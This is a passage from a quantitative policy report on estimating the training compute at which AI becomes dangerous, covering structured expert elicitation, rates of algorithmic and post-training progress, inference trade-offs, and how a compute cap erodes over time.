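| Delphi | Anonymous feedback over several rounds | Experts revise until their answers converge or stop changing |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private estimates | The analyst averages the second estimates |
| SHELF | A meeting with a facilitator after private estimates | The group agrees on one distribution |
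| Classical model | None required | The analyst weights experts by their results on test questions |

Delphi is the oldest of the four methods, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces the core principles of the other three to it. Critics of Delphi think it pushes experts to agree. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, contrasts this pressure to agree with the classical model, which uses the experts' uncertainty.

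IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Its discussion is meant to clear up wording and share evidence, so experts may still disagree at the end. Experts answer each question in four steps, giving a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and their confidence that the range contains the truth. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) adopts this format to reduce overconfidence. In SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, the group looks for the distribution that an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion.

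IDEA seems the safer choice for estimating how much training compute makes AI dangerous. A cap depends on the lower tail of the distribution, and a group that has to agree may leave out the view of the one member who thinks the dangerous level could be very low.

### Cooke's weights

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model to give more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Three quantiles divide the possible answers to each test question into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formulas. For N questions, with a share s_k of the true answers in interval k and an expected share p_k, the analyst calculates:

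T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k/p_k)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The information score is higher when an expert gives narrower ranges. It is the average over the questions of Σ p_k ln(p_k/r_k), where r_k is the share of the question's total range that interval k covers. The total range contains the true answer and every expert's quantiles, plus a margin of 10% on each side. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, or zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

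Here is an invented example with 20 test questions, two experts and the algorithms of 2026.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four intervals | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |
| Stated chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP | 20% | 0% |

Expert B gives narrower ranges, but the true values fall outside them far too often. The chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP would be 10% with equal weights, but is almost 20% with Cooke's weights.

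When Cooke and colleagues set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the results on the rest, performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. This partly answers *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), which criticizes early comparisons for using the same questions to weight the experts and to score the results. Its other objection, that the comparisons relied on Cooke's own measure (calibration times information), still applies. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won because they produced narrower distributions, which is a doubtful advantage if the narrowing trims the lower tail.

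Good test questions are also hard to find. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports advice that the method probably needs more than ten. For danger-onset compute, an analyst could ask experts to estimate a model's training compute shortly before its developer publishes the figure, or to estimate the score of an unreleased model. But if AI progressed unusually fast that year, experts would miss many such questions in the same direction, and the formula would count this one surprise as many separate mistakes. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68% when the questions were related. In three real studies, 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

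Even 20 independent questions are a weak test of an expert's 5% quantile, which matters most for a cap. Suppose the truth falls below that quantile 15% of the time, three times as often as it should. The expert still has an 18% chance of at most one such miss in 20 questions, and would then look well calibrated at the low end.

### A sample question

With invented details, a question that fixes all four conditions of danger-onset compute could read as follows:

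> A model is dangerous if it can break into a defended company network and copy a specified file, without human help, in at least half of its attempts. The same job would take a team of professional hackers 40 hours. What is the least training compute, in FLOP, a developer would need to produce such a model? Assume the best algorithms and data that any developer has on October 1, 2026. The developer is the most efficient in the world, and may spend a year on fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and tools, using methods known on that date. Include the compute used for this work and for generating synthetic data in the total. Each attempt may use $10,000 of inference compute, and no safeguards restrict the model. State your 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles as powers of ten. If you think it's possible that no amount of compute would be enough, state how likely that is.

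If the question leaves out a condition, each expert will fill it in differently. The next table estimates the effect with figures from earlier sections.

| Missing condition | Two possible readings | Difference in the answer (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Bar | Success in 70% or 99% of tasks | 2.5 |
| Date | Algorithms of 2026 or 2028 | 1.0 |
| Post-training effort | None, or gains equal to 20 times the training compute | 1.3 |
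| Actor | A training recipe at the 10th or the 90th percentile of efficiency | 1.6 |

The first row uses the invented slope of 1.5 logits per order of magnitude, and the second assumes that the compute requirement falls to a third of its previous value each year. Two experts with identical beliefs about AI could therefore give answers more than six orders of magnitude apart, twice the spread of the proposed caps.

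Such gaps do cause problems for real participants. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with the help of a given language model. The experts wanted to know how strong the victim's defenses were, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve its hardest task every time or only once. Seven experts answered every question, but the researchers had to discard the answers of two of them because they had misread the question.

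### What experts have answered so far

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group that studies prediction, ran the largest relevant exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on catastrophic risks forecast spending on the largest AI experiment, the price of computing power, and how efficiently developers could train an image classifier. FRI did not ask them how much compute transformative AI would require.

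*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar) and *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) use these answers as inputs to the two models but keep the models' own compute requirements. The last two rows of the table show the participants' answers when FRI asked them directly about transformative AI, which it defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year.

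| Source of the forecast | Median year for TAI | Chance of TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Approach, Epoch AI's inputs | 2036 | 76% |
| Direct Approach, XPT experts' inputs | 2052 | 65% |
| Direct Approach, XPT superforecasters' inputs | 2065 | 53% |
| Biological anchors, XPT superforecasters' inputs | About 2090 | About 35% |
| XPT experts, asked directly | Not asked | 16% |
| XPT superforecasters, asked directly | Not asked | 3.75% |

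The superforecasters may have thought that TAI needs far more compute than either model assumes, or that compute is not the main obstacle. An analyst can't tell which from their answers, and so can't use the answers to derive a compute distribution. Also, only 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 19 experts answered the relevant questions, and only five to seven of those experts specialized in AI.

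Epoch AI's staff polls for the Direct Approach come closer to the target because the answers determine a compute level, but they were informal and drew on a single organization. METR (2025) reports a survey with FRI that at least used effective compute as its unit. The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would accelerate threefold by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

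Other researchers have asked experts about danger without asking about compute. Murray and colleagues told their panel that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without AI. The experts raised this to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model able to solve the hardest tasks in Cybench. An analyst could estimate risk from compute by combining estimates like these with a curve of Cybench scores against training compute. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a later panel of nine experts, whose estimates varied more for open-ended quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities. Their estimates of how much AI would help also varied more when the benchmark task was harder. Danger-onset compute is open-ended and concerns models that can do hard tasks, so we should expect experts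 to disagree widely about it.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years from 18 of 24 types of AI risk, including weapons and cyberattacks. If the largest training runs keep growing fourfold a year, they will reach about 10^30 FLOP in that time. Assuming the harm comes from a model trained during those five years, the estimates imply at least a 10% chance that AI becomes dangerous at or below 10^30 FLOP with the algorithms of 2031. This bound is loose because the study's examples of catastrophe range from a million deaths to $100 billion in losses.

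FRI also surveys a standing panel of computer scientists, economists and other specialists every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If it arrives by then, the median expert expects it in 2050. These forecasts are for a very demanding level of ability, so they are a poor guide to when narrower dangers begin.

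In the autumn of 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford invited 379 experts to take a survey about AI thresholds, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). The experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so the survey could not produce a FLOP figure. On average, they were close to neutral on whether to define some thresholds by training compute (0.28), and they disagreed with each other more about this statement than any other. They leaned against having a single compute threshold (−0.53) and firmly agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20).

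### How reliable the answers are

People can contradict themselves when a question is reworded. About 36% of the XPT experts put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 at 50% or more, but 61% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072. The median expert also gave TAI a 16% chance by 2070, but gave the economic growth that defines it only a 10% chance by 2100. The order of questions also affects answers. When Murray and colleagues presented tasks from easiest to hardest, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Mentioning an existing legal threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, in a compute question could shift answers toward it.

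The XPT forecasters were also too confident. The superforecasters' 90% range for yearly growth in spending on the largest training runs was 6% to 11%, and the experts' was 6% to 20%. Epoch AI's range, extrapolated from past growth, was 34% to 91%. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, GPT-4 had cost about $50 million before they submitted that forecast.

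The 22 specialists at a workshop held by Jackson, Raman and colleagues thought that useful estimates require knowledge of both AI and the field of the threat, and that few people have both (*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). Fame is not a good way to find these people. Cooke wrote in the magazine *Resources* that forecasting skill does not correlate with citations or status.

Some researchers have tried using language models in place of human experts. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the simulated experts' estimates of how much AI helps attackers were often much lower than the human experts' estimates, and less uncertain. Both differences would make a cap look safer. Jackson and colleagues also warn that the method is circular, because the system making the estimate is the same kind of system as the one whose danger is being estimated.

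Members of an expert panel may not form their opinions independently. Most people who could estimate the compute level at which AI becomes dangerous have read Cotra's report and Epoch AI's estimates, and discussion brings their views closer together. Participants in Murray and colleagues' study held their discussions in two groups. One group decided that a capable model would help criminals a lot because many of them lack technical skill. The other decided that puzzle-like test tasks reveal little about the messy work of building real malware, and gave lower estimates. The wide range in the study's results comes largely from this split.

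More discussion may not settle such disagreements. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an FRI project that looked for questions whose answers would change the minds of concerned and skeptical forecasters. The two groups' forecasts of an AI catastrophe were 22.7 percentage points apart, and the project expected that the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 1.2 points of that gap by 2030. Reporting only the panel's median would hide such disagreements.

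The people who know most about training runs often work for the companies that a cap would restrict. Participants in Schuett and colleagues' survey strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set (1.54). Those from the private sector slightly opposed using training compute to identify systems for closer scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favored it (0.79). This difference could reflect bias, but people in industry may also know of problems that outsiders miss. A panel should therefore publish its members' employers and show whether the answers change when it leaves out company staff. Experts appointed by governments raise a similar problem.

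### Correcting for slow forecasts

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), FRI concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This suggests lowering such experts' estimates of the compute at which AI becomes dangerous, by an amount that depends on why they underestimate progress.

Suppose that a panel expected AI to solve a benchmark in three years and it took one and a half. If the compute of the largest runs grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude a year. Solving the benchmark therefore took 1.6 orders of magnitude less effective compute than the largest runs would have reached by the panel's date. If the experts foresaw this growth, they overestimated the requirement by that much. But if they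 expected effective compute to grow half as fast, their estimate of the requirement was right. The XPT forecasters similarly underestimated how fast spending would grow.

The panel's ranges may also need widening. If its 90% ranges contain the true answer only 60% of the time on test questions, the analyst can widen them by a factor of 1.95, assuming a bell curve. The table applies both corrections to an invented panel answer with a median of 10^28.5 FLOP and a 90% range from 10^26 to 10^31.

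| Correction | Median onset (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) | Chance of an onset at or below 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^28.5 | 5% |
| Wider range | 10^28.5 | 20% |
| Median lower by 1.6 orders | 10^26.9 | 28% |
| Both | 10^26.9 | 38% |

Widening the range is easier to justify than lowering the median by the full 1.6 orders of magnitude, because experts can underestimate benchmark scores and still be right about real attacks, as the more skeptical group in the malware study would argue. A better-designed panel would forecast a model's benchmark score given its training compute and the date of its algorithms. The errors in those forecasts would then show directly how far to adjust the panel's estimates of the compute required.

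## How better algorithms, post-training and inference compute lower the onset

Each estimate of danger-onset compute holds only for the methods of its date, but a cap has to work for years afterward. On a logarithmic scale, the correction for later methods is a subtraction:

log₁₀(onset at date t) = log₁₀(onset at the reference date) − A − P − I

A is the gain from better algorithms and data since the reference date. P is the gain from better post-training, and I is the gain from using more inference compute than the reference estimate is based on. All three are in orders of magnitude, so a gain of 1 means a developer can cross the danger bar with a tenth of the training compute.

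Nobody knows the three gains exactly, so each needs its own distribution. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, for example, sets the baseline for A at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, with an 80% interval from 0.24 to 0.78. These figures come from image recognition, so the model adds a multiplier in case other kinds of AI improve at a different pace.

### Adding the gains without counting them twice

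As an example with invented numbers, suppose the onset with 2026 methods has a median of 10^28 FLOP and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. An analyst expects that over the next two years, better algorithms will lower the onset by 1.6 orders of magnitude (standard deviation 0.7), better post-training by 0.7 (standard deviation 0.4), and more inference compute by 0.5 (standard deviation 0.3). The median onset for 2028 is then 2.8 orders of magnitude lower, at 10^25.2 FLOP.

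If the four quantities are independent, their variances add up to 1.5² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0.3² = 2.99, so the standard deviation is 1.73. The 10% quantile falls from 10^26.1 to 10^23.0 FLOP, slightly further than the median, because the distribution is also wider.

The gains are probably not independent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that AI systems may take over AI research relatively early, which could speed up all three at once. If the gains were perfectly correlated, their standard deviations would add up to 1.4 before squaring. The total standard deviation would be 2.05, and the 10% quantile would fall to 10^22.6 FLOP.

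Errors in A can also cancel errors in the reference onset. An analyst who credits algorithms with more of the past rise in test scores will estimate a higher onset for 2026 but a faster fall afterward.

Double counting is a different mistake because it also shifts the median. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute several improvements to language models saved, first separately and then together. Multiplying the separate savings predicted a 21.7-fold saving, but the combined saving was only 7.9-fold. Using the predicted figure would have put the onset 0.44 orders of magnitude too low.

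A, P and I can overlap in the same way. Some published rates of algorithmic progress already include post-training, so an analyst who uses one of them should set P to zero. If the reference onset is based on the scores of models that already reason at length and use tools, P and I should include only later improvements.

### Competing rates of algorithmic progress

The usual figure, a factor of three a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They took the Chinchilla formula and replaced model size and data with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially over time, so that a later model reaches the same error with fewer parameters and less text. When they fitted this to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months.

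Their data cover only pre-training and stop in 2023. The method also assumes that all developers have equally good algorithms at any one time. Anson Ho, the lead author, acknowledges in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that this is false. He adds that, according to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

Other sources give similar rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two more estimates, with halving times of six and seven and a half months. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the other comes from the falling prices of open models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year but cites only one study, from 2024.

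Ho and colleagues got a higher figure in 2025 from their scale of general capability. Across the three Llama families, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units on average, while better algorithms and data add about 0.3 units a year. A year of progress is therefore equivalent to about 0.77 orders of magnitude more compute, or nearly a factor of six. The result depends heavily on which family is used, with Llama 2 implying a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. Including statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50.

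The highest estimate is from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level on a capability index, the paper draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached that level with the least compute so far. On the median line, the compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year, and a subjectively weighted average of the lines gave a factor of about 60. Both figures include post-training. The paper's forecast for the following year was a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

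Such lines often rest on a few models, and Ho notes that the approach has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as a factor of 30,000 a year. Readers of the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* also objected that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks. Ho's best guess, including post-training, is a factor of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The last column of the table applies each rate to the invented curve from the opening section, which has a median of 10^27 FLOP with 2026 algorithms. On that curve, a cap of 10^25 FLOP leaves a 10% risk in 2026.

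| Estimate | Factor per year | Includes post-training | Fall in onset over two years (orders of magnitude) | Risk under a 10^25 FLOP cap in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | No | 1.0 | 25% |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | Partly | 1.6 | 39% |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | Yes | 2.0 | 50% |
| MIRI, median line | 16 | Yes | 2.4 | 60% |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | Yes | 3.6 | 84% |

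The rate also depends on how hard the target is, as Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains for image recognition. If the target is easy, even old methods can reach it with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. Old methods might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard target, which makes better algorithms seem responsible for nearly all of the progress. Most danger bars are hard targets, which is a reason to suspect that rates from ordinary benchmarks are too slow for them.

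### Catch-up and frontier progress

Estimates disagree partly because they measure two kinds of progress. Catch-up progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is how much better methods improve the leading models each year.

Pilz and colleagues trace two effects to the same improvements in efficiency. A given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more developers can reach it, and a given budget buys more performance, which keeps the biggest spenders ahead. If all developers had the same methods, and each method helped equally at every scale, the two effects would proceed at the same rate.

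In practice, followers have the advantage of knowing that the goal is reachable, and they can copy published methods and train on the leader's output. MIRI's method also selects the most efficient model at each date, while the most capable models may be ahead because of a larger budget. Ho and colleagues found a similar gap in their own data. The yearly factor was about 6 among the most capable models, but about 9, with a range from 3 to 40, among those with the best algorithms for their date. Danger-onset compute is the least that any developer needs, so the factor of 9 fits it better.

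The catch-up rate matters once a model has crossed the bar. If GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level in cyber with 10^27 FLOP, a follower could reach it with 10^25 FLOP after 4.2 years if the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, after two years at a factor of 10, or after a little over one year at a factor of 60. These times assume that the compute needed for a given level of hacking ability falls as fast as the compute needed for a given score on general benchmarks.

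The catch-up rate may be much lower for some abilities. Outside mathematics, most of Zhang and colleagues' curves hardly moved over time, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain every year. An analyst should therefore choose a separate rate for each capability threshold.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Researchers measured most of these rates while the largest training runs were growing quickly, and Gundlach and colleagues think this growth produced most of the apparent progress. They trained small transformers, the design behind modern language models, and compared them with LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

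They then extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of training compute for notable models in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers increased compute efficiency by a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance between model size and data increased it by a factor of 3.7. The improvements whose benefit did not depend on scale together added only a factor of 2.6.

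If they are right, a cap would slow the algorithmic progress that weakens it. Developers under the cap would still find better methods, but they would not get the extra gain from applying them to ever larger runs, and they might overlook methods that help only at large scale. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up from the same project, estimates progress at a factor of only about 1.6 a year when data and model size stay fixed. At that rate, the onset falls by about 0.4 orders of magnitude in two years.

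The evidence for this is thin. Ho notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the extrapolation to larger budgets covers up to five orders of magnitude. The experiments also didn't test better training data, which he thinks may account for much of the progress. In early 2026 he observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data contributed. Developers under a cap could keep improving their data, so a factor of 1.6 is probably too low to use when setting the cap.

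### Post-training and distillation

A compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an enhancement. P is its base-10 logarithm. Gundlach and colleagues took the measure partly from *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a 2023 paper by Tom Davidson and three co-authors. Heim and Koessler cite gains of 5 to 20 times, which put P between 0.7 and 1.3. Better tools and prompts can account for much of such a gain. Those that raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified were equivalent to about 0.8 orders of magnitude more training compute.

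Reinforcement learning has since added further gains. Gundlach and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the shift to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, or one order of magnitude. Reasoning models also use much more inference compute, so part of that gain belongs in the inference term, I. An analyst who subtracts a full order of magnitude for reasoning training and then subtracts more for the long answers it produces counts some of the gain twice.

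Ho says there is too little public data on post-training compute to calculate a trend for P. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including practice environments for reinforcement learning, so P has probably kept growing. As a rough check, two years of pre-training progress at a factor of 3 a year, plus one order of magnitude for reasoning, comes to 1.95 orders of magnitude. This is close to the 2.0 from two years at Ho's factor of 10 a year, which includes post-training.

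Distillation can save even more. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of an earlier language model, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, a saving of 1.5 orders of magnitude, not counting the compute used to train BERT. A distilled model mostly learns what its teacher can already do, so distillation lowers the onset mainly for bars that some model has already crossed. Ho and colleagues' factor of 6 excludes distilled models, so it may understate how fast abilities spread to small training runs.

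Under a cap, developers could still distill older models trained above the limit into new ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains MIRI's draft treaty, counts 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these have public weights. The draft treaty would require developers to show inspectors all the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, which could reveal distillation, but this requirement would not cover smaller runs.

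### Trading training compute for inference compute

An analyst can estimate I from Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate of about 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one order of magnitude of training compute. Suppose the reference estimate is based on $10 of inference per task, and an attacker spends $10,000 per task. The attacker uses three more orders of magnitude of inference compute, so I is 3/1.4, or about 2.1 orders of magnitude of training compute.

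That is closer to a maximum than to a typical value, because extra inference has diminishing returns. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognize a success. A hacker can see at once whether an exploit works, but a novice cannot easily tell which of a thousand laboratory protocols is correct.

Because of this exchange, Ord warns that inference could undermine rules based on training compute. A cap applies before training, and users can raise their spending on inference at any time afterward. Barnett agrees that governments may have to monitor inference as well, but he suggests that dangerous amounts of it may require large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

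A rough calculation makes that less reassuring. MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s (an NVIDIA chip) unmonitored, and such a cluster performs about 10^22 operations a week at full speed. A model with 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens needs just under 10^24 FLOP to train and about 1.8 × 10^11 FLOP to write one token. Even at a tenth of full speed, the cluster could use this model to write more than 5 billion tokens a week, over 2,000 times the 2.5 million AISI allowed for each hacking task. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate, the difference would equal a gain of 2.4 orders of magnitude in training compute, although the returns would probably run out well before then.

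### MIRI's separate limit on post-training

Developers could still improve existing models under a cap on new ones. MIRI's draft agreement therefore prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its main cap, and counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues explain that governments can't prevent people from using weights that are already public, but can prevent large modifications to them.

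The limit reduces P but doesn't eliminate it. If fine-tuning adds about 1% to training compute, as Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024, then 10^23 FLOP is just enough for ordinary fine-tuning of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The limit would block heavy reinforcement learning but allow many enhancements that use less compute. It doesn't cover prompting or tools, because they don't change the model's parameters.

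The post-training limit would also be harder to enforce than the main cap. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take nearly two years to reach the main cap of 10^24 operations but only about ten weeks to reach the post-training limit of 10^23. Someone with one small, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the post-training limit within a year, even at a third of full speed.

### How fast a fixed cap erodes

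Barnett describes the cap eroding in two stages, though he does not settle on a rate. At first, developers become able to train dangerous models with less compute than the cap allows, so governments have to lower it. Later, developers can train such models on clusters too small for inspectors to monitor. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that needs a cluster of 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If the compute required falls by a factor of 3 a year, the same model needs only about 1,000 in 2024. Chips also deliver about 1.3 times as many operations per dollar each year. The hardware improvement doesn't change the onset in FLOP, but together the two trends cut the cost of reaching a given capability by a factor of about 3.9 a year.

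Suppose governments set a cap of 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and lower it as fast as the onset falls. The cap would reach 10^22 FLOP after 4.2 years if the onset falls by a factor of 3 per year, 2.6 years at a factor of 6, or 1.1 years at a factor of 60. The largest unmonitored cluster could perform 10^22 FLOP in a week, so inspecting only large data centers would no longer be enough to enforce the cap.

The erosion may also be uneven. Scher and colleagues credit the transformer alone with a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute needed, about two years of average progress, and worry that the next such invention could arrive with little warning. Their draft lets the head of its technical body change the cap immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it.

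The draft also restricts research on better algorithms, since these would reduce A directly. Barnett thinks governments would need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors would track any further progress by monitoring training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. But those runs could use only approved techniques, so inspectors would learn little from them about a covert project's methods.

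## The earliest dangerous capability among several

A training-compute cap has to be low enough to prevent whichever dangerous capability would arrive first. A government might have separate probability distributions for the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous through cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. To set the cap, it needs the distribution of the lowest of these three amounts, which is usually shifted toward less compute than any of the separate distributions.

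Let F_i(c) be the chance that capability i begins at or below compute level c. The chance that it has not begun is 1 − F_i(c). If the onsets are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that none has begun, so:

P(minimum ≤ c) = 1 − ∏(1 − F_i(c))

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for a hacker who can enter a network through either phishing or a software flaw.

Onsets are rarely independent, but two bounds hold however they are related:

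largest F_i(c) ≤ P(minimum ≤ c) ≤ sum of the F_i(c), or 1 if the sum is greater

The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one capability has appeared can't be smaller than the chance for the most likely one. The upper bound holds because the sum of the individual chances counts every such case at least once, and more than once when several capabilities have appeared.

Suppose, for illustration, that three capabilities each have a median onset of 10^28 FLOP with 2026 algorithms and a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. At 10^26 FLOP, each has a 9% chance of having begun. The chance that at least one has begun is 25% if they are independent and 9% if they always begin together. It can't exceed 27%, the sum of the three probabilities. An analyst who doesn't know how the onsets are related can therefore use the sum, which at low caps is close to the answer under independence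 but could overstate the risk almost threefold.

### Why the onsets of general models move together

A general model acquires its abilities from the same training, so more compute tends to improve many of them at once. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analyzed 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks and found that a single weighted average of the scores accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models. Epoch AI found that benchmarks in different fields correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks in the same field, with median correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 respectively.

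Some of this is because newer models are better at almost everything, so any collection that spans several years will show high correlations. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%.

Reasoning models may also be making abilities less correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found a second factor of borderline significance, which seems to reflect being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. If abilities do become less correlated, the earliest dangerous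 capability will probably appear at a lower compute level than the older data suggest.

A shared-factor model represents this by splitting each onset into two parts:

log₁₀(onset of capability i) = S + D_i

S is the same for every capability and reflects how much compute it takes to reach a given level of general ability. D_i reflects how much more or less compute capability i requires. If the D_i are independent of S and of one another, and all have the same variance, the correlation between any two onsets is ρ = var(S)/(var(S) + var(D_i)). For a fixed S the onsets are independent, so the analyst can draw a value of S, apply the product formula, and average the results over many draws. The next table shows the results for the three invented capabilities.

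| Correlation between onsets | Chance that at least one begins at or below 10^26 FLOP | Median of the earliest onset (FLOP, 2026 algorithms) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 25% | 10^26.8 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 10^27.1 |
| 0.8 | 16% | 10^27.4 |
| 1 (always together) | 9% | 10^28 |

Using the benchmark correlations as ρ would be a mistake, because they describe how models compare with one another, while ρ describes how an analyst's errors about the onsets are related. A wrong rate of algorithmic progress would shift the estimates of all the onsets in much the same direction, but an error about where a danger bar lies on a test affects only one capability. In the earlier example of extrapolated test scores, the choice of bar moved the onset more than the choice of slope did, so a ρ of 0.5 seems at least as defensible as 0.8.

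When capabilities share a factor, learning where one begins also changes the estimates for the others. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the first invented capability turns out to begin at 10^26.5 FLOP. The median for each of the other two then falls from 10^28 to 10^26.8 FLOP, and the chance that each begins at or below 10^26 FLOP doubles to 19%. OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cyber is therefore also a reason to lower the estimate for automated research.

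### Which capabilities belong on the list

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds chemical and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation and autonomy to the three capabilities that the main developers track. Each addition can only raise the chance that at least one capability on the list has emerged. The table shows the size of this increase, assuming every capability has the same invented distribution as before.

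| Capabilities on the list | Chance at or below 10^26 FLOP if independent | Chance with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 6 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 62% | 24% |

How early the capabilities appear matters more than how many are on the list. Adding a fourth capability with a median of 10^31 FLOP to the first three barely changes the chance. Adding an independent one with a median of 10^27 FLOP raises it from 25% to 44%, as much as adding three more like the first three. Analysts would do better to look for early candidates than to aim for a complete list.

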